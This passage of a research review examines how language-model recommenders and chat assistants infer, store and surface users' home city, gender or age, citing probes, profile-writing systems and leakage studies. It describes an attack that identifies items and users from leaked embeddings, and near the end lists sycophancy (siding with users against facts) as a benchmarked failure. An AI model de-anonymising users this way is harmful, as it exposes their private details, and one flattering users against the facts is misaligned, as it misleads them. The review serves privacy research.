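Results for location vary much more. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, report that an attack on unprotected text found the location 59% of the time on one set of comments and 33% on SynthPAI. They call the first set PersonalReddit, the name of the 2023 study's real data, but describe it as question-and-answer pairs, which better fits the released synthetic comments. Yan and colleagues got 74% for location on synthetic text with Llama 2 13B, an older and fairly weak model. This range suggests that accuracy depends more on how many clues the text contains and how strictly researchers score near misses than on the model.

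Newer tests of other attributes point the same way as the 2023 study. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025)

 
reports that GPT-5 was the best of the models tested at guessing age, gender and race from profiles on X. A name alone was a strong clue to gender, and posts and pictures helped with the other two. The study did not test location.

### Trustpilot reviews

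Two studies have used reviews, although neither gave a model a real person's full history. *You Are What You Write* (Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia, 2022) used reviews from Trustpilot, a site where customers review companies. Reviewers there can state their gender, birth year and place of residence, so most of the labels come from the reviewers themselves. Other researchers collected the data in 2015 from the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany, France and Denmark. Each exact place appeared too rarely to use, so the location label is the country.

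The study tested embeddings rather than asking a model questions. A language model of the time, such as BERT or GPT-2, turned a single review into an embedding. One small classifier learned to predict the star rating from the embedding. Another, called a probe, learned to predict the reviewer's country, gender or age group, to test whether these attributes could be read from the model's internal numbers.

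For reviews in English, the probe did best with a model called RoBERTa, naming the right country 81% of the time. The sample had 146,381 reviews from the United Kingdom and 43,879 from the United States, so a program that always answered "United Kingdom" would be right about three times in four. Using the wording of a single review improved accuracy over that baseline by perhaps six percentage points.

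In the other languages, the probe was almost always right because nearly all the reviews in each language came from one country, such as France for French. This is little evidence of inference, since the collection left out Belgium, Quebec and other places that would have made the task difficult. The collection also does not cover Norway, so many of its "Norwegian" reviews are probably Danish ones that a language detector misidentified.

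Plant and colleagues then tried several defences. They scored the probe by F1, and it began between 0.63 and 0.77 for country in English. The most successful defence was gradient reversal, which trains the system to predict stars while penalising it whenever the probe succeeds. It brought the country score to 0.65 for every language model. That number has a simple explanation. If a share p of the reviews come from the commonest country, a probe that always names that country gets an average F1, weighted by the size of each group, of

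2p² / (1 + p)

With p = 0.755, this is 0.65. Gradient reversal had therefore reduced the probe to giving the same answer every time, while the F1 of the star predictions fell only from 0.714 to 0.705. The method needs examples labelled with the attribute it is meant to hide, so it isn't guaranteed to hide attributes that nobody labelled.

Defences based on random noise could backfire. One of them replaced words with others that have similar embeddings, and the probe's country score rose for all seven English models, including from 0.77 to 0.81 for RoBERTa. In a sample that mixed all the languages, adding noise directly to one model's embeddings raised the score from 0.60 to 0.86. Plant and colleagues suggest that the noise pushed the groups of reviews in different languages further apart. The original score of 0.60 is suspiciously low, because a review's language nearly always reveals the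 country in this collection. The study may therefore understate how much an embedding reveals.

### Synthetic reviewers

The other study tested newer models on several reviews by the same person, but the people were invented. In *SocialMaze*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assigned each user one of three age groups and one of three genders, then had one of five language models write that user's product reviews. Another model read the reviews and guessed the user's age group and gender. A random guess would get both right 11% of the time.

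GPT-4o got 79%, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 60%. People averaged 74%. The test had no location question.

Xu and colleagues warn that the task measures whether the guessing model shares the stereotypes of the models that wrote the reviews. A synthetic reviewer's "true" age comes only from an instruction in a prompt. If the writing models make women over 55 mention their grandchildren, a guessing model that associates grandchildren with that group will score well, even if few real women of that age mention them in their reviews.

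Four of the models taking the test had also helped to write the reviews, so the researchers checked whether this gave them an advantage. Those four averaged 75%, and the other eight averaged 70%. The gap was less than one point when the comparison included only the four strongest of the others. This suggests that a model gains little from being tested on reviews written by its own model family. A larger problem remains, because models from different companies learned from much of the same text and probably share many of the same stereotypes.

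### The missing test on real review histories

No published study appears to have measured how often a modern language model correctly infers a reviewer's home city from their real review history, mainly because suitable data is scarce. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes the lack of real-world datasets for research on attribute inference. The main labelled collections of writing listed in *SPARC* (2026) all consist of social-media text or imitations of it.

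*Point of Interest Recommendation Methods in Location Based Social Networks* (2017) treats the city where a Yelp user is most active as their home. Labels made this way can't show whether a model infers home cities more accurately than counting reviews does.

*RLPF* (2024) trains a model to write user summaries that help predict what the user does next. In one example, based on a person's Google reviews, the summary placed their activity in New York state before the training and in the New York City metropolitan area afterwards. This is a single example, and the person's actual home is unknown, but it suggests that training for better predictions can make a summary more precise about location without anyone asking for that.

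A proper test would need perhaps 1,000 volunteers who share their review histories and say where they live, how long they have lived there and where they work. Researchers should recruit them without looking at the reviews first and report results for everyone, including people with only two reviews, to avoid repeating the selection problem of the Reddit study. They should test each model on places and dates alone, on text with the place names removed, and on the full histories, to measure how much the writing adds to the list of places.

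The model's accuracy means little without a baseline. The obvious one is the majority city, chosen by the same simple vote as on Foursquare. Suppose this rule is right for 700 of the 1,000 volunteers and the model is right for 760. The comparison depends on the volunteers for whom only one of the two is right. If the model alone is right for 90 people and the rule alone is right for 30, the model's net gain is 60. Luck would rarely produce a net gain of more than about 22 (twice the square root of 120, the number of people for whom only one is right), so the model would have learned something from the text or the dates. The researchers should also report how often the most common home city in the sample is the right answer. That figure can be high, as the English Trustpilot result shows.

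The test should also measure calibration, which is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) is a useful start. It allows the answer "Unknown", includes separate questions about current home and birthplace, and has a confidence scale from 1 to 5. A probability would be better, because nobody can check whether a confidence of 4 is too high. Researchers can group guesses by stated probability and compare that probability with the share of correct guesses in each group, as in these invented results.

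| Model's stated probability | People | Share who live there | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 84% | 11 points |
| 75% | 300 | 72% | 3 points |
| 45% | 300 | 45% | None |

Weighting each gap by the number of people gives an average error of 5.3 points. The main problem, which the average hides, is that this model is overconfident when its confidence is highest. A model would produce that pattern if it counted a commuter's errands near the office as separate clues to home, as in the Bradford example. Testing models on volunteers who commute between cities would show whether they make this mistake.

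## Where a recommender keeps an inferred detail and how it changes recommendations

The tests described so far asked a model directly for someone's city or age. In a recommender, a guess about someone's home may affect the suggestions even if no one asked for the guess, or it may remain in the system without affecting them.

An inferred detail can be recoverable, used or surfaced, and these are easy to confuse. It is recoverable if someone with access to part of the system could extract it. The system uses it if changing the detail would change the output. It surfaces if it appears in text that someone reads. A recommender could store numbers from which an engineer could work out that a reviewer lives in Leeds, yet rank films for her as it would if she lived in Exeter. It could also recommend Leeds noodle bars to her without naming the city. Evidence that one of these is true of a detail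 is therefore weak evidence for the others.

### Five places to look

| Place | What it holds for the invented reviewer | What it takes to extract "Leeds" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reviews in the prompt | All eight reviews and the businesses' listings | Reading them |
| Written user profile | "Parent in Leeds, probably from a Polish family" | Reading it |
| Text embeddings | A list of numbers for each review or business | A program that compares or classifies embeddings |
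| Learned user vector | One list of numbers fitted to her ratings | A classifier trained on other users' vectors |
| A chat model's activations | The numbers the model computes while it processes her text | A classifier, and access to the model's internals |

A system that works from raw reviews may not store a guess about where a user lives. The model rereads the reviews at each request, so it could place her in Leeds on Monday and reach no conclusion on Tuesday, whereas a written profile would keep Monday's guess.

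Researchers first promoted written profiles as a benefit to users. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposed replacing opaque numbers with text short and clear enough for a person to review and edit. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Google built for a video service with billions of users. When someone opens the site, the system checks a database for an up-to-date profile. If it finds none, a background job groups the person's recent videos by topic and sends a sample of the titles to a small language model, which writes a profile for the next visit. In one version, the system then turns the profile into an embedding and fetches the videos whose embeddings are closest.

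Those profiles cover only interests, and a filter rejects sensitive text. But the model also proposes related topics the viewer might enjoy, so part of the stored description is about things they have never watched. An interest such as Polish cookery could also pass the filter and still hint at the viewer's family.

A learned user vector is the list of numbers p(u) in the rating formula that older recommenders use. How much it reveals about where the user lives probably depends on the training task. A system trained to rank the places a customer visited above random ones has to learn roughly where she goes. Training only on the ratings people gave doesn't require this, because those ratings don't include a customer in Leeds rating a dentist in Sydney.

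The kind of item matters too, because books and films have no address. In a test in *ITDR* (2025), language models guessed people's attributes from the items in their histories. In the better of two training set-ups, four models got the location right for only 3% to 7% of people on a book site and an anime site. They got the country right for 32% to 59% of listeners on the music site Last.fm, but that test probably had just 37 listeners, since the percentages all match whole numbers out of 37.

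### What a probe can show

A probe is the kind of small classifier that Plant and colleagues trained to predict a Trustpilot reviewer's country from an embedding. Researchers train it on some people and check its guesses on others. The usual choice is a linear probe, which gives each possible answer c a score

score(c) = w(c) · h + b(c)

and picks the highest. Here h is the list of internal numbers, and training adjusts the weights w(c) and the constant b(c). Researchers keep the probe this simple because a powerful classifier might work out the city for itself from scattered clues, which would show little about what the system had already worked out.

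As with the Trustpilot probe, accuracy means little unless it is compared with the score from always giving the most common answer. Training the same probe on shuffled labels gives a second comparison, showing how well it does when there is nothing real to learn. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) used both comparisons on a recommender that works from written profiles. The probe predicted the most common film genre in each of 1,500 customers' histories with 44.9% accuracy, better than the 40.6% from shuffled labels but worse than the 53.0% from always answering "romance".

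Even a perfect probe does not show use. Suppose a recommender represents each person by two numbers, a liking for spicy food and a 1 or 0 for living in Leeds, and computes

predicted rating = 3 + 0.5 × spice + 0 × Leeds

If a recommender stored a user's city in a number that didn't affect its predicted ratings, a probe could identify every Leeds resident from that number, yet the city would never change a rating. To test whether a recommender uses a detail, a researcher has to change that detail, keep everything else the same, and check whether the output changes more than it does after an irrelevant edit.

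### Recovering films and books from their embeddings

The "sensitive attribute" in *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) is the title of a film or book. The study did not test location, age or any other personal trait, although its title suggests that embeddings give away facts about users. It did later identify users by their ratings.

Beková and Alves took the 10,000 most popular items from MovieLens, a film-rating dataset, and from GoodReads, a site for book reviews. They used six widely used text encoders to turn each item's description, with or without its title, into an embedding, a list of 384 or 768 numbers. They assumed an attacker who has the embeddings and the same encoder but not the original text. The attacker also has a list of candidate items, with either each item's title or a new description written by a language model.

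The attack needs no trained classifier. It embeds the text of every candidate and ranks the candidates by cosine similarity to the leaked embedding, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

similarity(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The researchers scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a correct item 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third, and so on, then averages over all items. They did not report a chance level, but a random ordering of n candidates would score (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n) / n on average, which is 0.0075 for 1,000 candidates and 0.0018 for 5,000. The ranges below run from the weakest encoder to the strongest.

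| What the service embedded | What the attacker had | 1,000 candidates | 5,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film title and description | Titles | 0.95–1.00 | 0.91–0.99 |
| Film description only | New descriptions | 0.70–0.82 | 0.61–0.73 |
| Book title and description | Titles | 0.73–0.95 | 0.64–0.90 |
| Book description only | New descriptions | 0.44–0.71 | 0.33–0.61 |

The rows with new descriptions are more impressive because the two texts came from different sources and matched mainly in meaning. Removing names and other identifiers from the film descriptions lowered the scores considerably, but they always stayed above chance. It also made a recommender's rating predictions worse, so the recommender may have been using some of the removed information.

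Identifying the items can also reveal who the user is. In a further test on MovieLens, the attacker knew a few of a person's ratings and tried to find that person in a table that showed items only as embeddings. For each known rating, the attack found the closest match among the items a candidate user had given the same rating. It then added up the matches for each user. A handful of ratings was often enough to rank the right person at or near the top.

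If the items were local businesses, an attacker could try to match their embeddings to public listings and count the cities, as Rocha did with Foursquare tips. Beková and Alves didn't attempt this. The matching might work less well than with films, because descriptions of two dentists probably resemble each other more than the plots of two films. The researchers cite earlier studies that recovered user traits, including gender, from ratings or from recommenders' lists of numbers for each user.

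### A written profile that barely affects the ranking

Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, built one of the best-known recommenders of this kind, which they call User Profile Recommendation. They used Amazon reviews of films and television (4,811 customers, with about 60 reviews each) and Tripadvisor reviews of hotels (9,765 travellers, with about 33 each). The data reduced every review to one sentence and one key word, or feature, such as "pool". The system scored each feature f for each user:

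U(f) = |average rating| × coverage × significance

Ratings here run from −1 to 1, and coverage is the share of the user's reviews that have the feature. Significance is the size of the average rating divided by its standard error, capped at 2. Suppose 6 of a traveller's 30 reviews are about breakfast, with an average rating of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Coverage is 0.2, significance reaches the cap, and the feature's score, U, is 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.2. A language model then received reviews for the five highest-scoring features and wrote a profile of up to 200 tokens. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to predict a rating from the profile and the item's title.

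This procedure happens to filter out many personal details. The profile writer receives no list of the hotels, and such lists were the best evidence of a user's home city on Foursquare. A remark about family reaches the profile writer only if it is in the same sentence as an important feature. The invented reviewer's full sentence about dumplings, including the mention of a grandmother, would reach it if "dumplings" were one of her top five features.

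The published example profiles describe only the user's taste. All three that Mamie and van den Bergh print are in the style of "I like romantic comedies with authentic love stories and lighthearted romance". But they are test inputs for an experiment on changing a profile, so they are poor evidence of what a model writes about a real customer. Ramos and colleagues had people judge generated profiles for fluency, informativeness, conciseness and relevance, but a profile that names the user's home town could still do well on all four.

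The profiles predicted ratings nearly as well as the older method, which learns a list of numbers for each user and item. On Amazon, the typical error was 0.944 stars with profiles and 0.925 with the older method. On Tripadvisor, it was 0.804 with profiles and 0.786 with the older method. When Mamie and van den Bergh repeated the work, the profile errors were 0.952 on Amazon and 0.809 on Tripadvisor.

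The reproduction's other results suggest the opposite. Mamie and van den Bergh replaced the romantic-comedy profile with one that favoured crime and mystery, then compared the predicted ratings of 330 romance, action and crime titles. The average rating rose by 0.07 stars, with similar increases in all three genres. Crime titles rose from 28% to 30% of the top 50.

The researchers then edited the model's activations directly. They computed the average difference between activations for crime profiles and for romance profiles, and added a multiple of that difference at the positions of the profile's words.

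| Strength of the edit | Probe's probability of a taste for crime | Average predicted rating of crime titles | Average rank of crime titles, out of 330 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 3.999 | 176.9 |
| 1 | 55% | 3.997 | 176.8 |
| 4 | 100% | 3.991 | 176.8 |
| 8 | 100% | 3.984 | 176.8 |

The edit added the same difference that the probe measures, so it was bound to change the probe's output to some extent. The more important result is that the recommender kept offering the same titles, even though the probe's output now indicated that the user was a devoted crime fan.

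Mamie and van den Bergh attribute this to the training. Every example was an item the customer had chosen and reviewed, so the model never had to learn which items a user would not want, and instead learned to raise or lower all of a user's ratings together. In another test, the recommender ranked an item each customer had reviewed against 99 others. Given only titles, it placed the reviewed item above 54% of the candidates on average, where chance is 50%. Ranking items by popularity scored 70%, and an older method trained to rank items scored 81%.

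Adding "lives in Leeds" to a profile in this recommender would probably shift all of the reviewer's predicted ratings by a similar amount, which would do little to move Leeds hotels up the rankings. Other systems may not have this weakness, because it comes from how the researchers trained one small model.

### What one added sentence does

Current models respond to a fact about the user in their prompt. In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small open model Qwen3-8B a list of 25 films or songs that a person had liked, and asked for recommendations. They then repeated the request with one true sentence added that gave the person's gender, age group or both, such as "The user's profile: gender is female."

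Language models often answer differently when a request is merely reworded, so Gan and Dong also tried three paraphrases that added no personal fact. They measured the change in the top 20 on a scale from 0 (the same list) to 1 (nothing in common), with more weight on the top places. For GPT-5.6 Terra on films, the change was 0.495 with paraphrasing alone and 0.571 with the added fact. Adding the fact changed the list more than paraphrasing did for all three models, on both films and songs, by 0.027 to 0.076. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the whole change would have seemed to come from the personal detail, although most of it was noise.

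The direction of the change is clearer evidence that the recommender uses the detail. Gan and Dong scored each item's popularity from 0 to 1, both within the user's group and among everyone, and subtracted the second score from the first. A film that scores 0.55 among women and 0.45 overall has a difference of 0.10 for a woman. The added sentence raised the average difference across the list by 0.055 to 0.068, depending on the model and dataset. So the lists moved towards what is typical of the person's group, although the person's own history had not changed.

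The experiment used true facts from account records, none of them about location. But a guess stored in a written profile would reach the model in much the same form, and the model could not distinguish it from a fact.

### Invented attributes

Many such guesses are wrong. Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, tested a published recommender in which GPT-4o writes user profiles from people's histories and fills in missing attributes. For 5,400 MovieLens users, the researchers could compare the results with the gender, age group and occupation that the users had given. Their error measure is

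error rate = 1 − (generated values that match the record / all generated values)

The last column below shows how often a rule would be wrong if it gave everyone the most common answer in the full MovieLens dataset of 6,040 people.

| Attribute | Error rate of the profiles | Error rate of the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 93% | About 87% ("student") |
| Age | 74% | About 65% (25 to 34) |
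| Gender | 25% | About 28% ("male") |

The profile writer did slightly better than the rule on gender and worse on the other two. Some of the occupation errors reflect strict scoring, because the model described many users as a "film critic", which isn't on MovieLens's fixed list of occupations. But the guess is also a poor inference, since everyone in the dataset rates films. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B also produced jobs outside the list, such as "film enthusiast".

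Getting the same profile twice doesn't show that it is accurate. When Park and colleagues generated the profiles twice, the occupation differed for only 15% of MovieLens users, so the model mostly repeated its mistakes. In the same check on Yelp reviewers, the "preferred city" differed for just 1% of users, the lowest rate of the six attributes tested, but Yelp has no record of reviewers' homes to check it against. The model could probably get the city from the businesses' listings, in which case it would consistently give the wrong city for someone who had only reviewed businesses while on holiday.

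False details can distort recommendations even though they reveal nothing true about a person. If a profile wrongly gave the invented reviewer's gender as male, a model like those that Gan and Dong tested would presumably favour items typical of men. She would see odd suggestions and have no obvious way to trace them to one wrong word. Other people and programs that read the profile may also treat its details as true, and a wrong religion or health condition can cause as much trouble as a right one.

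Errors in inferred details can also persist. Park and colleagues simulated five rounds in which users consumed whatever the system recommended and the system then retrained on the results. The error rate for occupation stayed above 93% throughout, and the share of MovieLens users labelled male rose from 85.9% to 86.8%. In a second recommender, they checked which past item the language model gave the most attention when choosing the next one. For 86% to 92% of users, it was an item the system had recommended in an earlier round. That figure fell to between 45% and 65% when half of the new items were ones people had actually chosen. Attention is an imperfect measure of influence. Real customers also ignore most recommendations, so the simulation is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

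### Recommendations for a trip

Some recommenders are designed to use the home city. A recommender for travellers has to separate what someone does at home from what they do away, because the invented reviewer's dentist and dry cleaner are no guide to what she wants in Lisbon. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a system from Foursquare and Yelp records in *SemPOI-RL*. It sets each person's home region by counting recent visits, with more weight on the latest. A home region is defined as any region where someone "lives or works for a period of time", so the system could correctly assign Leeds to someone who commutes there from Bradford.

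A language model, Qwen3-8B, then uses the person's visits in their home region to write a description of their likely travel style. An encoder turns the description into an embedding. Another model uses that embedding, along with the start, end and length of a trip, to fill in the stops between. In one example, a person had visited a bike shop, a track, a university, a boutique and a technology start-up in New York. The language model inferred "intellectual or academic curiosity" and an interest in innovation, and the system suggested a barbecue restaurant, a lounge and several music venues.

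Exact predictions were rare. On Foursquare, 2.2% of the suggested stops were the right place in the right position, against 1.9% for the best competing system. On Yelp, the figures were 2.7% and 2.5%. Without the step that trains the language model to infer travel styles, the Foursquare figure fell to 0.7%, so the written description affects the output.

The system uses the home region by design, since the region determines which visits the language model receives. It is less clear how much the region itself contributes, because Liu and colleagues removed other parts of the model in turn but not the split between home and away. They also can't show how often the region is the person's true home, because the data contains only visits.

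### Guessed identity in a chat model's answers

A shopping or travel assistant may also adapt to a user's identity without anyone designing it to. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) defines implicit personalisation as inferring a user's background from cues in the prompt and tailoring the response to it. Its example is the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests that the user is American and means a brown ball, while "colour" would suggest a British user who means a black and white one.

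Because a model's guess that a user is American or British can't be changed directly, Jin and colleagues changed the cue. They wrote 1,650 questions in both American and British English, keeping the meaning the same, and compared each pair of answers. All seven models they tested, including GPT-4, gave measurably different answers. Some of the difference may be ordinary sensitivity to wording, which Gan and Dong later found to be large. The method still suits reviews, where British phrases such as "fitted me in" and "school run" are similar cues.

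Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked inside the models they tested, which neither experiment above did. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all small and now dated, and simulated 14,000 conversations in which a user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or remarks from friends. Some users began by giving their age, gender, race or social class, and others gave none of these details. The topics were either neutral or stereotypical of some group, such as miso soup for Asian users. A linear probe predicted the user's group from the model's activations.

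When users had said nothing about themselves, stereotypical topics sharply changed the probes' predictions. The probe for Gemma predicted an Asian user 98.8% of the time after a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. The probes were trained on short introductions such as "I am a 16-year-old", so some of this change could reflect an association between Asian people and topics such as miso soup, rather than a firm inference about the user.

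The guess has some effect on the models' answers. When asked to write a story about the user at a festival from "my culture", Llama described Korean street food and K-pop, although the user had never mentioned Korea or any background. But when users asked directly, "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, so asking would have told users almost nothing about what the model had inferred.

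The models sometimes inferred the wrong detail even after a user had stated the right one. When simulated users gave their gender and then discussed hobbies stereotypical of another, such as a man interested in clothing design, the probe for Llama assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Stereotypes affected Gemma more. When its users had introduced themselves as white, or the topics were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic, the probe favoured the stereotyped group over the stated one. Gemma's answers to questions that only hinted at gender also mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often.

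Neplenbroek and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the user's stated group, much as Mamie and van den Bergh did with crime and romance. The three chat models mentioned that group more often after this edit, but the same kind of edit had not changed the recommender's rankings. So a probe result from one system can't settle the question for another.

No one tested a guessed home city in these conversations. The nearest result, cited by Neplenbroek and colleagues, comes from Kantharuban and colleagues (2024), who found that the neighbourhoods chatbots suggested were a poorer match for where people really live when the user was Black than when the user was white. A map service that guessed someone's race from their reviews could therefore send them to the wrong part of a city, even if it guessed the city correctly.

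## When an inferred detail appears in generated text

A detail surfaces when it appears in text that someone reads. The system may have just inferred it, as with Korea in Llama's festival story, or stored it earlier. The text can reveal a detail without stating it. For example, "ten minutes from your Friday gym" reveals a weekly routine, though it doesn't name a city.

Generated text can name a place without surfacing an inferred detail about the user. If an assistant suggests "a noodle bar in Leeds", the city comes from the bar's listing, but "a noodle bar near your home in Leeds" also tells a reader where the user lives. A practical test is whether the text reveals something about the user that the item and the request do not.

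Inferred details can appear in explanations of recommendations, reviews that a model drafts for the user, automatic replies from businesses, and chat answers. Published prompts show what the model receives in each case.

### Explanations of a recommendation

In *XRec*, Ma, Ren and Huang (2024) describe a system that writes a short reason why a particular user would like a particular item. It starts with a user profile, which a language model writes from a list of businesses the person has reviewed. The list gives each business's name, a description of the customers it suits and the person's review. The published Yelp example includes a bubble tea shop and a pizza place in Reno, Nevada, and the customer writes of the tea shop, "I go here at least once a week". The resulting profile lists cosy atmospheres, good drinks, friendly service and interactive activities, but mentions neither Reno nor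 the weekly habit.

The wording of the request probably explains this. The researchers asked only what types of business the user would enjoy and limited the answer to 50 words. A request for a general description of the user might well have produced "lives in Reno". One example can't show how often such details appear in the output.

A version of Llama 2 7B then receives the profile, the item's name, an embedding of each, and an instruction to explain in 50 words why the user would interact with the item. Its training examples come from customers' reviews, which GPT-3.5 Turbo condensed into reasons for liking a place. In one case, a customer described a date night with a fiancé, and the condensed reason recommended the restaurant for "future date nights". The detail is relevant to choosing a restaurant, but it also shows how a remark about someone's private life can enter the text a model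 learns to imitate.

Suppose a similar system recommends a Leeds noodle bar to the invented reviewer. An intrusive explanation would be:

"You live in Leeds and pass here on the school run, and the dumplings may remind you of your Polish grandmother's."

An acceptable one would be:

"You've given five stars to a café with good dumplings and to a hot curry, and this bar serves a spicy dumpling soup."

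The acceptable sentence refers only to opinions she published that are relevant to whether she would like the food. The intrusive one presents two guesses as facts, that she lives in Leeds and that her grandmother is Polish. It also shows her that the system has inferred something about her route on school mornings.

### Reviews drafted in the user's voice

In *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization*, Maram, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) had a model draft Yelp reviews for real users and compared the drafts with the users' own reviews. The prompt contains up to four of the user's past reviews, a description of the business (including its city and state), up to four reviews of it by other customers, and the star rating. The model must study the user's "writing style, tone, sentiment and content preferences" and then write what the user might write.

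A search program picks the past reviews that best match the request. For a noodle bar in Leeds, it would probably pick the invented reviewer's posts about the café and the curry house, so the prompt would include her remarks about the school run and her babcia. These reviews are included partly to show her style, but the model also receives their content. If the prompt includes other customers' reviews, a stranger's remark could also end up in a draft under her name.

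A second model then critiques the draft's tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and relevance over five rounds. None of these criteria concerns privacy, though the relevance check covers off-topic material and might catch a stray personal remark.

In *PeReGrINE*, Au and Lin (2026) built a similar test from Amazon reviews. They summarise each user's style in 11 numbers, including average sentence length and the frequency of words such as "I" and "my". They then choose the past reviews closest to that user's average and include them in full in the prompt. If a user often writes about herself, the chosen reviews will tend to be ones in which she does so.

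If a user notices an inferred detail in a draft, she can delete it before posting, so drafts are less risky than text that goes out without her approval.

### Automatic replies to reviews

*PARAN* (Park, Yun and Kim, 2025) describes a system that writes restaurants' replies to reviews on Baemin, a Korean food delivery app. The system uses only the review it is answering, not the customer's history. A model first writes two descriptions of the reviewer. One records what the review says about matters such as taste, portion size, delivery and companions. The other lists unstated traits, including gender, age group, diet and lifestyle. The researchers do not list home city among these traits. Both descriptions then go into the prompt for the reply.

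The invented reviewer's post about the curry house reads, "Best dhansak I've had. Ask for it hot." Nothing in it indicates her gender, but this method requires the model to guess. A reply such as "Glad it had enough kick for you, sir" would then reveal a wrong guess publicly, under her review.

The researchers measured how much wording each reply shared with the review and how varied the replies were, but not whether the guessed traits were right. Across 1,110 reviews, adding the two descriptions raised the overlap measures by an average of 4% to 11% over six models, although GPT-3.5 Turbo and the larger of two Llama models did worse. A reply can increase its overlap just by repeating the customer's words, so these gains are weak evidence that the replies suited the person.

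### Chat answers that name a place for no reason

Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a chat model knows the user's country and the request has nothing to do with place. They call it location leakage when the model brings in geographic references anyway. Let x be such a request, c the added text that gives the user's country, and f the model's reply. The function leak(reply, country) is 1 if the reply mentions that country and 0 if it does not. The two rates to compare are

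λ₀ = average of leak(f(x), country)

λc = average of leak(f(x, c), country)

In an invented example that uses a city instead of a country, researchers send a model 100 requests such as "write a limerick about a lost button" and count the replies that contain the word "Leeds". They find 1 when the model has no profile and 18 when it has a profile that gives the user's city as Leeds. So λ₀ is 1%, λc is 18%, and the profile raises the rate by 17 percentage points.

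The ratio of the rates is 18, but ratios are unstable when the baseline is close to zero. If two of the first hundred limericks had mentioned Leeds, the ratio would fall to 9, while the rise would only fall from 17 points to 16.

Col and Chan paired 100 open-ended requests from the Infinite Chats collection and 52 creative-writing prompts with each of the 193 countries the United Nations recognises, which gave 19,300 and 10,036 requests. They supplied the country in a short block marked as a user profile, in a general instruction that began "You are a helpful assistant for a user in", or in both. On Infinite Chats, no model named the country in more than 0.04% of replies when it had no location. The table shows the rates when the models were given a location.

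| Model | Profile block | General instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

When a user in Kiribati asked for a metaphor about time, Qwen3-8B began, "Time is a tide in Kiribati". The creative-writing prompts produced a similar pattern. Qwen3-8B reached 21.3% with the country in both places, compared with baselines of 0.2% to 0.8%.

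The country's position in the prompt mattered a great deal for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the country four times as often when it was in the profile block as when it was in the general instruction. Every model named countries in Oceania more often than average, and usually named countries in Asia less often. A country's income per head had no clear relationship with how often models named it.

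The study's most striking figure is a rise in leakage to 793 times the baseline, for Llama 3.1 8B with the country in both places. That baseline was 8 replies out of 19,300, which Col and Chan rounded to 0.04%. The raw counts give a ratio of 765, and 8 more baseline mentions would have halved it to 383. The rise of about 32 percentage points is a more robust result. The count of 1,714 leaks for Llama with the profile block looks wrong, because a rate of 22.3% implies about 4,300.

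The counting method can miss mentions of a country and count false ones. A program searched each reply for the country's name or any word of more than three letters in that name. It would miss a reply that mentioned Bishkek but not Kyrgyzstan, and it might count a fairy tale about a kingdom as a mention of the United Kingdom. The researchers also cut replies to 500 characters, so they may have missed later mentions. Separately, one published version of the general instruction ends with "avoid being generic", which could encourage a model to add local details.

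Col and Chan also replaced the country with the word "Unknown". Llama 3.1 8B then used that word in 0.5% to 2.9% of replies, and sometimes treated it as a real place, in phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown". They conclude that a profile block affects the output even when it has no content. The strange phrases support this conclusion, but the claimed increase of up to 72 times does not, because it compares how often "unknown" appears with how often country names do.

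The researchers gave each model the user's country, so this study did not test inference from reviews. It is still relevant to what happens after a model infers a detail, because a guess such as "lives in Leeds" in a written user profile would reach a chat model in much the same way as their profile block did. Nobody has tested whether a city leaks into generated text as often as a country, or whether one line in a long profile has as much effect as a line on its own.

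### Benchmarks for overuse of personal information

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, wrote 1,700 questions to test whether assistants with a memory of earlier conversations overuse it. They divide overuse into three types:

- **Irrelevance** is bringing personal details into an answer that doesn't need them, as if the invented reviewer asked how tides work and the answer mentioned her gym.
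- **Sycophancy** is siding with the user against the facts, which includes confirming a memory that doesn't exist.
- **Repetition** is giving nearly the same answer to different questions, such as steering every question about food back to hot curry.

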